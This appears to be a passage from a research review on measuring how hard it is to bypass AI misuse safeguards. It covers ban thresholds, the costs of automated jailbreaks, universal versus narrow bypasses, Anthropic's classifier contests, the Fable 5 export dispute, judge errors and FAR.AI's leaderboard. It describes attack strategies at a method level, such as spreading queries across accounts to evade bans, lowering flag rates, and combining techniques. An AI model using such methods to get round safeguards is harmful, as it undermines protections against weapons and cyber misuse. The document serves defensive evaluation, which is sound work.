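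Innocent users can also look like attackers. Stills from a security camera are nearly identical, for example, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that similarity checks may flag them. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) used internet addresses to stand for accounts, and notes that this merges users who share an address. A service that banned by address could therefore block everyone in an office because of one person's queries. The same paper considers an attacker whose accounts each send no more queries than a typical customer, so a simple limit on volume would miss all of them.

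The monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the filter alone blocked. An attacker can deliberately raise this rate. The researchers caused the monitor to block about another 5% of harmless queries by contributing 250 queries, 0.1% of the traffic.

A ban does more damage than a refusal, so a service would normally wait for several flags before banning an account. Suppose it waits for 20. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of conversations, an ordinary user would reach 20 flags after 40,000 conversations on average. But the probe that Alfano and colleagues built flagged 5.7% of harmless security requests. At that rate, a security professional would reach 20 flags after about 350 requests. Anyone reporting a ban rule should therefore say how often it would ban legitimate heavy users.

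### Reading a price when bans are switched off

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had beaten two deployed filters using only their decisions on each query. The attack ran on accounts exempt from bans. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

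These prices show that neither filter could withstand a long search when judging one interaction at a time, but not what an ordinary customer would have paid. The UK AI Security Institute says repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban, and it recommends monitoring patterns across traffic instead of relying on a better filter. When Sabolić and colleagues ran the same attack against their monitor, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to zero until they adapted the attack.

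The prices also cover only running the finished attack. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. $330 is therefore far too low an estimate for the first attacker. It would be a better estimate for later attackers if somebody released working code, which the institute has not done. Both companies have since added measures against this attack, so the same budget may no longer be enough.

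### From queries to accounts

A simple calculation shows how much enforcement can change the cost. If a search needs N queries, the detector flags a share s of them, and the service bans an account after B flags, then

accounts needed = N × s ÷ B

Suppose a search takes 100,000 queries and the detector flags half of them. If each account is banned after 20 flags, the attacker uses up 50,000 ÷ 20 = 2,500 accounts, and each account lasts about 40 queries. On the same assumptions, the 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filter would have required 16,500 accounts. Even at one dollar per account, the accounts would have cost 50 times as much as the queries.

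That estimate assumes that the attacker would run the same search with bans switched on. A sensible attacker would try to raise fewer flags, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with images. The second row below shows an imaginary search that makes ten times as many queries but has only 1% of them flagged:

| Search | Queries | Flags | Accounts, no bans | Accounts, ban after 20 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
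| Fewest queries | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Fewest flags | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 500 |

The search with fewer queries costs less when the service doesn't enforce bans, but the other search may cost less when it does. A service that links accounts could change these costs again by closing many accounts at once.

A tester should report the numbers of queries, flags and accounts separately, and state whether bans, rate limits and monitoring across accounts were active during the test. If the tester was exempt from these measures, a reader can still use the number of flags to estimate how many accounts the same search would have used under a given ban rule, but not whether a search designed with that rule in mind would have needed fewer.

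## What counts as a bypass

The number of queries an attack needs means little unless the tester says what the attack had to achieve. Getting one harmful request past a filter usually takes far less effort than finding a method that gets useful answers to most requests in a field such as chemical weapons, yet testers may call either one a "success".

### Four events behind one success rate

An attack on a chatbot can succeed in four senses:

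- The filter fails to flag the exchange.
- The model complies instead of refusing or changing the subject.
- The answer would help someone do harm.
- The same method works on many different requests.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attack prompts, 20 for each of 50 harmful requests. The filter passes 200 prompts, the model complies with 80 of them, and 20 of the answers contain enough correct detail to be useful. The attack success rate is 20%, 8% or 2%, depending on which of these the tester counts as a success. If all 20 useful answers are for the same two requests, the attack produced useful answers for only 4% of the requests.

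Published tests differ in what they count as a bypass. Kanwat's search got past a guard model on 47 of 50 requests, but there was no model behind the guard to answer them. Nasr and colleagues counted an attack on an AI agent only if the agent carried out the planted instruction.

When a filter checks an answer while the model is still writing it, a report needs to define whether a late flag counts as a failure, because the user may have already read the harmful part. In one of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags the exchange at any point, and they note that this may understate the attacker's success. In an earlier Anthropic test, one participant seemed to have broken the system completely, but the company then found a software error that had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. Anthropic didn't count this as a failure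 of the classifier, which had worked, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

### Universal and narrow bypasses

A universal bypass is a single method that works for most harmful requests in a domain, while a narrow bypass works only for particular requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* concentrates on universal bypasses because an occasional lucky answer is of little use to someone without training who wants to make a weapon. Such a person needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

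They illustrate this with a simple model in which a project's steps are independent and equally hard. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. At 90% per step, it is 35%.

Anthropic's documents set different thresholds for calling a method "universal". The 2025 paper requires success on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues require only a majority, as does Anthropic in a description of its safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety research group, has used a threshold of 75%. In its tests, Anthropic has usually reserved the word for methods that succeed on every question in a list of eight or ten. A method that succeeds on six of eight questions therefore meets only some of these definitions.

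A method that covers 40% of requests is narrow by all of these definitions, but it may be enough for a particular attacker. In the ten-step model, it almost never helps with every step (about one time in 10,000). But real attackers can learn some steps from textbooks, so they only need the method to work on the rest. They can also combine methods, though this helped only slightly in Anthropic's first test. No single report produced fully detailed answers to more than five of the ten questions, and the best participant reached six by combining reports.

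The 40% figure may be unreliable. If a method gets answers to four of ten questions drawn at random from a domain, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage runs from 12% to 74%. The figure also depends on which questions are chosen. In that test, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, but only four answered the hardest. Listing the requests a method unlocked is more informative than labeling it "narrow".

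### A request with an ordinary defensive use

Asking a model to find flaws in a program is routine work for the people who maintain it, and also how an attack on it might begin. After a dispute over its model Claude Fable 5, described below, Anthropic published the four categories its filters use for such requests:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
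| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

The company deliberately blocks many low-risk requests so that it is less likely to miss dangerous ones. A prompt that gets one of these low-risk requests past the filter gives the attacker nothing new. It counts as a success if the tester asks whether the filter failed to flag it, but not if the tester asks whether the answer was useful for harm.

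Anthropic's draft severity scale is meant to capture this difference. It scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, but if the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 whatever the other scores. The company's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same output today would be level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

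This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it makes the score depend on which tools are used for comparison. If "existing tools" includes other companies' latest models, the same bypass is rated less severe each time a competitor releases a more capable model, even though the filter hasn't improved.

### Three tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen prompts and answers. The company trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution". In 2024 and 2025 it tested them in three ways, each with its own definition of success:

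| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private contest, 183 active participants | One method that answers all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model | None of 113 reports |
| 10,000 synthetic attack prompts | An answer that covers at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer | 4.4%, against 86% without the classifiers |
| Public challenge, 339 participants | One method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions | One participant |

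The private contest offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, and participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. The prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance shows little about a filter that customers would tolerate. The result also depends on the level of detail required. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at half the detail an unprotected model gives, but none contained answers to more than five at full detail.

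Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than they defeated the filter. Anthropic checked each answer against a list of points that an unprotected model's answer would contain. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the points. Anthropic's researchers believe many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted.

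For the synthetic test, Anthropic used an improved version that added far fewer refusals and far less computation than the earlier one. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Some of the attack prompts were written to get around classifiers, but nobody adjusted the prompts in response to this version's verdicts.

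The 86% success rate without classifiers is much higher than the roughly 14% that attackers achieved against ordinary safety training on a sample of prompts from the private contest. The models, grading rules and prompts all differed. The researchers had removed synthetic prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training, but they hadn't filtered the contest prompts this way. Only about 16% of the contest prompts worked on such a model, so a filter that flagged nothing would have appeared to stop about 84% of them. The fair measure of the classifiers on the contest prompts is therefore the drop in success rate from 14% to 0.5%, not the 99.5% of prompts that failed.

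The public challenge ran for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal bypass. Another's method was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer supplied for the last. The other two had detailed answers to every question but no single method that met the contest's definition.

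Anthropic could therefore describe the same week as four defeats or one. Four matters more to someone worried about a determined attacker, since an attacker who gets every answer doesn't care whether one method produced them all. For judging the danger that a method will spread, one is more relevant, because other people need little skill to reuse a universal bypass.

The challenge favoured the attackers in some ways. An automated grader gave them feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker may have longer than a week.

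### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues describe three later designs and compare them with the older one. They count a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
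| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None in the contest |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but the evidence that it is more secure than the cascade is weak. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be one or none nearly half the time. Even at the older design's rate, a result this good would occur about one time in nine. The systems also protected different models, and the contest's rules changed over time.

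Attackers used the one vulnerability in the final system to get answers to at least six of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal bypass, by which they mean a method that gets answers to all eight. But their footnote defines a universal bypass as one that succeeds on "a majority of target queries", and this attack would probably meet that definition.

They also disclose in a footnote that experts outside the contest, using substantial effort and automated tools, did find universal bypasses of the two-stage cascade. A reader who saw only the contest results would have thought there were none.

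Defenses with several layers still need adaptive tests. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues report in *STACK* that standard attacks never succeeded against one pipeline of input and output classifiers, while an attack designed to defeat the stages in turn succeeded 71% of the time.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The difference between a narrow and a universal bypass became a matter of government policy in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, went to the public. Within days, an outsider claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

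On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

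According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the administration acted on national security grounds because it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos's abilities this way, but treats it as unconfirmed because it rests on anonymous sources.

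In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal bypass. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

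Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own checks, several less capable models found the same flaws and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported bypass gave an attacker little new, but weaker evidence that the filter had worked as intended. Anthropic calls the case borderline and the work routine defence, but its published categories list exploit development among the high-risk uses that the filter is supposed to block.

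The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the strongest argument on the government's side. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the public would have access to much the same thing. On this view, the Amazon report matters mainly as a sign of how easily someone might uncover worse flaws than the ones it found. A single narrow bypass can't show whether that would be easy or hard.

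On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, The Next Web reports, Anthropic promised to search for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models. The settlement did not require either side to accept the other's definition of a serious bypass.

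Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That rate covers one known attack and doesn't show how the classifier would handle a version adapted to evade it. Anthropic says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model had become more restrictive about coding and basic biology.

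Five months later, Anthropic chose to pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with the pace of development. The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Anthropic attributes mainly to securing the model's weights and improving its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

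### When the judge is wrong

Most tests use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, since nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. In the public challenge, Anthropic estimated that its automated grader's refusals to grade had affected the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automated judges in research. It compared four widely used judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers from five kinds of attack on four open models, and found the judges, on average, only slightly better than a coin toss. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

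That result is based on human ratings of only those answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. This selection left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the four judges would score better on a complete set of answers. It also means the study can show how many reported successes are false, but not how many real ones StrongREJECT missed.

There appear to be many false successes. The paper lists 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones but reverses the percentages, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that the lowest harm ratings were the most common. If so, only 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

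An error rate like this matters most for attacks that make many attempts. To correct for it, the experimenters multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

At a precision of 22%, only 22% of the counted successes are real, so a reported success rate of 80% falls to about 18%. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which resubmits a request with random changes, went from the most successful attack to the least successful after this correction. The correction doesn't undermine the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand.

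The correction assumes that each reported success rests on a single flagged answer. If a tester collects five flagged answers to the same request, and each has an independent 22% chance of being truly harmful, there is a 71% chance that at least one is. The experimenters recommend collecting several for this reason. Asking several judges to vote helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

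The human ratings establish that the model complied, but not that the answer was useful. The raters assessed only whether the model had tried to comply, so an answer containing code that couldn't run might still count as harmful.

### Whether a bypass makes answers worse

Attacks that disguise a request or its answer can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult but harmless science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about 15% under the second.

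Some researchers conclude that reported success rates exaggerate the danger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work where many supposed jailbreaks produced invented or useless instructions, and other work where models wrote answers that only sounded harmful. If that is typical, a filter that forces attackers to disguise their requests heavily provides some protection even when they get past it.

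Cunningham and colleagues agree that such attacks tend to damage answers, but they are more cautious about relying on this. Because one of their two attacks did much less damage than the other, they think someone could probably find another that does even less. An expert may also be able to correct errors in a degraded answer that a beginner couldn't spot. And a more capable model could lose half its advantage over an older model and still give better answers.

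A tester can safely measure how much a bypass method degrades a model's answers by running it on harmless questions with known answers. But a multiple-choice score may understate the damage to a long procedure, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

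## The attacker's cost and what a failed attack shows

Once testers have settled what counts as a bypass, they can report how much effort one takes. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal bypasses in every system whose safeguards it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). All of those systems would therefore get the same yes-or-no result, although one bypass took an expert ten minutes and another took more than seven hours.

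### Hours, dollars, computation and bounties

Testers express the attacker's cost in four main units, and each leaves something out. Expert hours count a person's work but not what their software does. For example, in a test described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the lab's staff used a custom program to send an unnamed chatbot thousands of prompts before it gave a harmful answer. Dollar figures often include only the fees for querying the model, not wages or the cost of writing the attack software.

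*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures an attacker's effort by the total computation an attack uses. Two attacks that make the same number of queries can use very different amounts of computation, and some models that look robust when testers count queries take little computation to break. Gradient attacks needed much more computation against larger models, but size gave minimal protection against ready-made templates. An attacker could also reduce the computation needed to attack a larger model by preparing the attack on a smaller one and transferring it. For a single model, the computation needed varied up to about fivefold between kinds of harm, so an average can hide how little one of them requires.

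Developers report computation too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card says that the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal bypasses. One A100 would need 80 years to do that much work. This is evidence of a serious search, but the computation needed per bypass also depends on how many bypasses the search found.

If a well-publicised $20,000 bounty for reporting a bypass goes unclaimed for a year, finding a bypass may cost more than that, or people who have one may be able to sell it for more elsewhere. For most companies, there is no such price to observe. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

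### Expert time at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute timed its experts as they developed universal bypasses. It counted only bypasses that produced answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
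| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with public weights against a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The roughly fortyfold increase in the top row is the institute's main evidence that safeguards have improved. The two attacks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests. But the expert who needed ten minutes used a weakness that was already public, so that figure leaves out the time someone else had spent discovering it. The later model required a new attack. The comparison therefore shows how long a skilled attacker would have needed on each occasion, not how much harder it had become to invent an attack.

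Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He attributes the improvement to companies' investment in filters and training, because more capable models were only slightly more robust in a public contest. He says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved. If so, a stronger team needed seven hours to break the later model, and the fortyfold increase understates how much better its safeguards were.

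The time an attack took also applies only to the version tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal bypass of the safeguards against cyber misuse in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

### FAR.AI's tests of four models

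The fullest attempt to put prices on bypasses comes from FAR.AI, the research group that Gleave heads. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three could carry a harmful request on their own, while the others added to a request, changed its format or followed it up. The researchers drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

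They tested the combinations on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals were technical requests that subject experts had reviewed, and half were plainer requests with obvious harmful intent. Running every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers used a three-stage funnel for each model and domain:

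1. They tried each combination on eight goals and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other goals and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 goals and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75%, or 54 goals.

The table counts a combination once if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Universal bypasses among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost per bypass, random search |
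|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's advantage is larger in percentages than in raw counts, because the expert chose half as many combinations. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the choices to either model.

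The average cost is the money spent on testing divided by the number of bypasses found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. But an attacker needs only one bypass and has to confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests, runs the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. That attacker would spend $206 on the same model and domain, or $954 without the screening. All three figures come from the same experiment, so any report of the cost needs to describe the attacker.

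FAR.AI published the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires safeguards to stop known or easily discovered versions of these attacks from reliably eliciting practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues use this static test sensibly. They say that a model that fails lacks defences other companies already use, but that one that passes may still be insecure.

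### How grading errors affect the counts

Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an attack counted as successful only if all three agreed. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

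The false positives can't explain the results for Grok and Gemini. At a rate of 2.3%, a combination that never worked would get credit for fewer than two of the 72 goals on average, far short of the 54 it needed.

The graders' misses could have hidden some universal bypasses. A combination that worked on all 72 goals would get credit for about 55 on average, just above the threshold of 54. If the graders' errors were independent, it would miss the threshold about a third of the time. In biology, the graders missed a third of successful attacks. At that rate, the same combination would get credit for only about 48 goals on average and would reach 54 about one time in twelve.

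This matters because the random search found no universal bypass for biology in any of the four models. Strong filters could also explain that result, since all four services blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model generated an answer. In most other domains, Grok and Gemini blocked few or none. The data don't separate the two explanations.

Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the other domains. The reviewers checked 200 answers from two earlier models by the same companies, and their final review found no successful attack that the graders had missed.

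### What zero successes establish

A search that finds nothing can still put a limit on how common bypasses are, provided that the tries are independent and drawn at random. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 failed tries the bound is about 0.3%, because a higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. An attacker who searches the same way therefore needs at least 333 tries on average. If each try costs $2, then

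expected cost ≥ $2 × 1,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $667

The bound in this example is a third of the $2,000 the tester spent, and the same ratio holds for any number of tries at any price. To show in this way that a bypass costs at least $100,000 on average, a company has to spend about $300,000 on failed attempts.

The bound applies to the average attacker, and some attackers will be luckier. If each try had exactly a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker with $200 could make 100 tries and would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

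Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to estimate a minimum cost of about $14,200 for models and domains without a universal bypass. This is much higher than $667 because an attacker has to test each combination on many requests to learn whether it is universal. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That claim is too strong because their formula estimates an average. If the average were $14,200 and each combination had the same chance of working, about one attacker in ten would find a bypass for less than $1,500.

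The minimum is the same for every model and domain in which FAR.AI found no bypasses, so it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also isn't directly comparable to Grok 4.5's $58, which is an average over many bypasses. The estimated cost of one confirmed bypass of Grok 4.5 ranges from $102 to $206 across the four domains where FAR.AI found any. The minimum for the two stronger models is about 70 to 140 times as high.

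Even a low success rate can leave many bypasses. With more than 100 million possible combinations, a 0.3% success rate would mean at least 300,000 bypasses, yet a random sample of 1,000 combinations would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

### Why the bound doesn't cover a better attacker

The probability p depends on the attacker's search method as well as the detector, so failed random tries put an upper limit on p only for random search. In the earlier example, where only one of 1,048,576 combinations passes, a tester who tries 1,000 at random will find nothing 99.9% of the time. At $2 a try, finding the bypass would cost about $1 million on average by random search, but at most $62 if the attacker gets feedback on each feature.

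More random tries would tighten the bound for random search but wouldn't show how well a guided search would do. The only way to learn about a better attacker is to test one, and the result will again apply only to attackers no better than the one tested.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because repeating a search for so many combinations and goals would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The expert-chosen combinations weren't adaptive either, since the expert didn't revise them after seeing the models' responses.

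Other tests of the two strongest models suggest that the omission matters. Penligent, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's system card as saying that the UK AI Security Institute found universal bypasses for cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some within hours. FAR.AI later found none in the same domain. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks between the tests. But the institute expected further testing to find similar methods.

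*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and an earlier Claude model with four families of automated attack. Attacks that only disguised a request almost always failed, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts. These attacks succeeded on individual requests and were not necessarily universal bypasses.

The zeros have some value as a comparison. The same toolkit broke Grok and Gemini hundreds of times, so it didn't fail against Claude and GPT because it was broken. Timm and colleagues also found that the expert's combinations and the random ones did best against the same models and domains. An attacker limited to ready-made techniques in July 2026 would probably have found Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol much harder to break than Grok or Gemini.

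Applying the rule of three to hours of human effort also assumes that people are as likely to succeed in the first hour as in the last. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 is a counterexample. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they spent about 2,640 hours in the first five days, when nobody got all eight questions answered. The rule of three would then predict at most 1.2 such successes, on average, in the remaining two days, but four participants succeeded. People learn from failed attempts, so a test that ends early may stop just before they succeed.

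### From cost to risk

Developers who know that a bypass takes seven hours still need a way to judge whether that is long enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the question of what thresholds developers could set on such measurements, and refers to a worked argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical company whose model, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm.

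Members of a red team try to get harmful requests answered, and the company records how many each person gets answered over time. It measures the effect of account bans separately and adds the delay they cause. The result is E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If someone would make Q requests a day without safeguards, then with safeguards

time needed for r requests = r/Q + E(r)

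The company uses this time to estimate how often attempts succeed:

annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts each year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the company's model gives the added risk, which the paper calls uplift.

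Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and each has a 10% chance of success once the model has answered 100 requests. Without safeguards, someone making five requests a day gets those answers in 20 days. Suppose safeguards add 60 days. If half of the people would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 80, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 1 a year to 0.1, a 90% reduction, even though everyone who persists gets past them.

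The argument that the risk stays below a chosen threshold rests on these premises:

1. The model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one identified route to harm. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
2. The test requests represent the help that novices would need.
3. The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use.
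4. Members of the red team are more competent on average than the novices, have at least the same resources, and have good reasons to try hard.
5. The model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.
6. The company doesn't overestimate how much time bans cost an attacker.
7. The risk model doesn't underestimate the danger, either now or during the month after the safeguards suddenly stop working.
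8. The estimated risk for the coming month is below the threshold, and the company will strengthen safeguards or restrict access within a month if a test predicts that the risk will exceed it.
9. The safeguards stay in place.

The safety case deals with better attackers in its fourth premise. The red team only has to match the novices in the first premise, not every possible attacker. This makes the argument manageable but narrow, because it doesn't cover a well-funded group with its own experts. The first premise has to rule such groups out, and the evidence for it is expert judgement.

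The seventh premise is also difficult to establish. The risk model assumes, for example, that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues call the risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a company can choose cautious values. Nobody can directly measure the share of people who would persist for 80 days. In the example above, raising that share from one in 20 to one in five would raise the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.4 a year.

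Subtracting the existing risk also makes the result depend on other companies' models. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model that is easy to break, the risk without the company's own model is higher, so the added risk is lower. Safeguards that would otherwise fail could then pass because the competitor's are worse.

### When somebody else has paid

One objection to measuring cost is that one person can pay to develop a bypass and then give it to everyone. If an expert charges $200 an hour, a bypass that takes seven hours to develop costs $1,400. If 100 people split that cost, each pays $14, and a person who finds the bypass online pays nothing. The attack that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026 likewise took months to develop but cost only a few hundred dollars to run.

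*Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI report, describes one such case, in which a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and low-skilled attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The model's weights are public, so the developer can't correct copies people have already downloaded.

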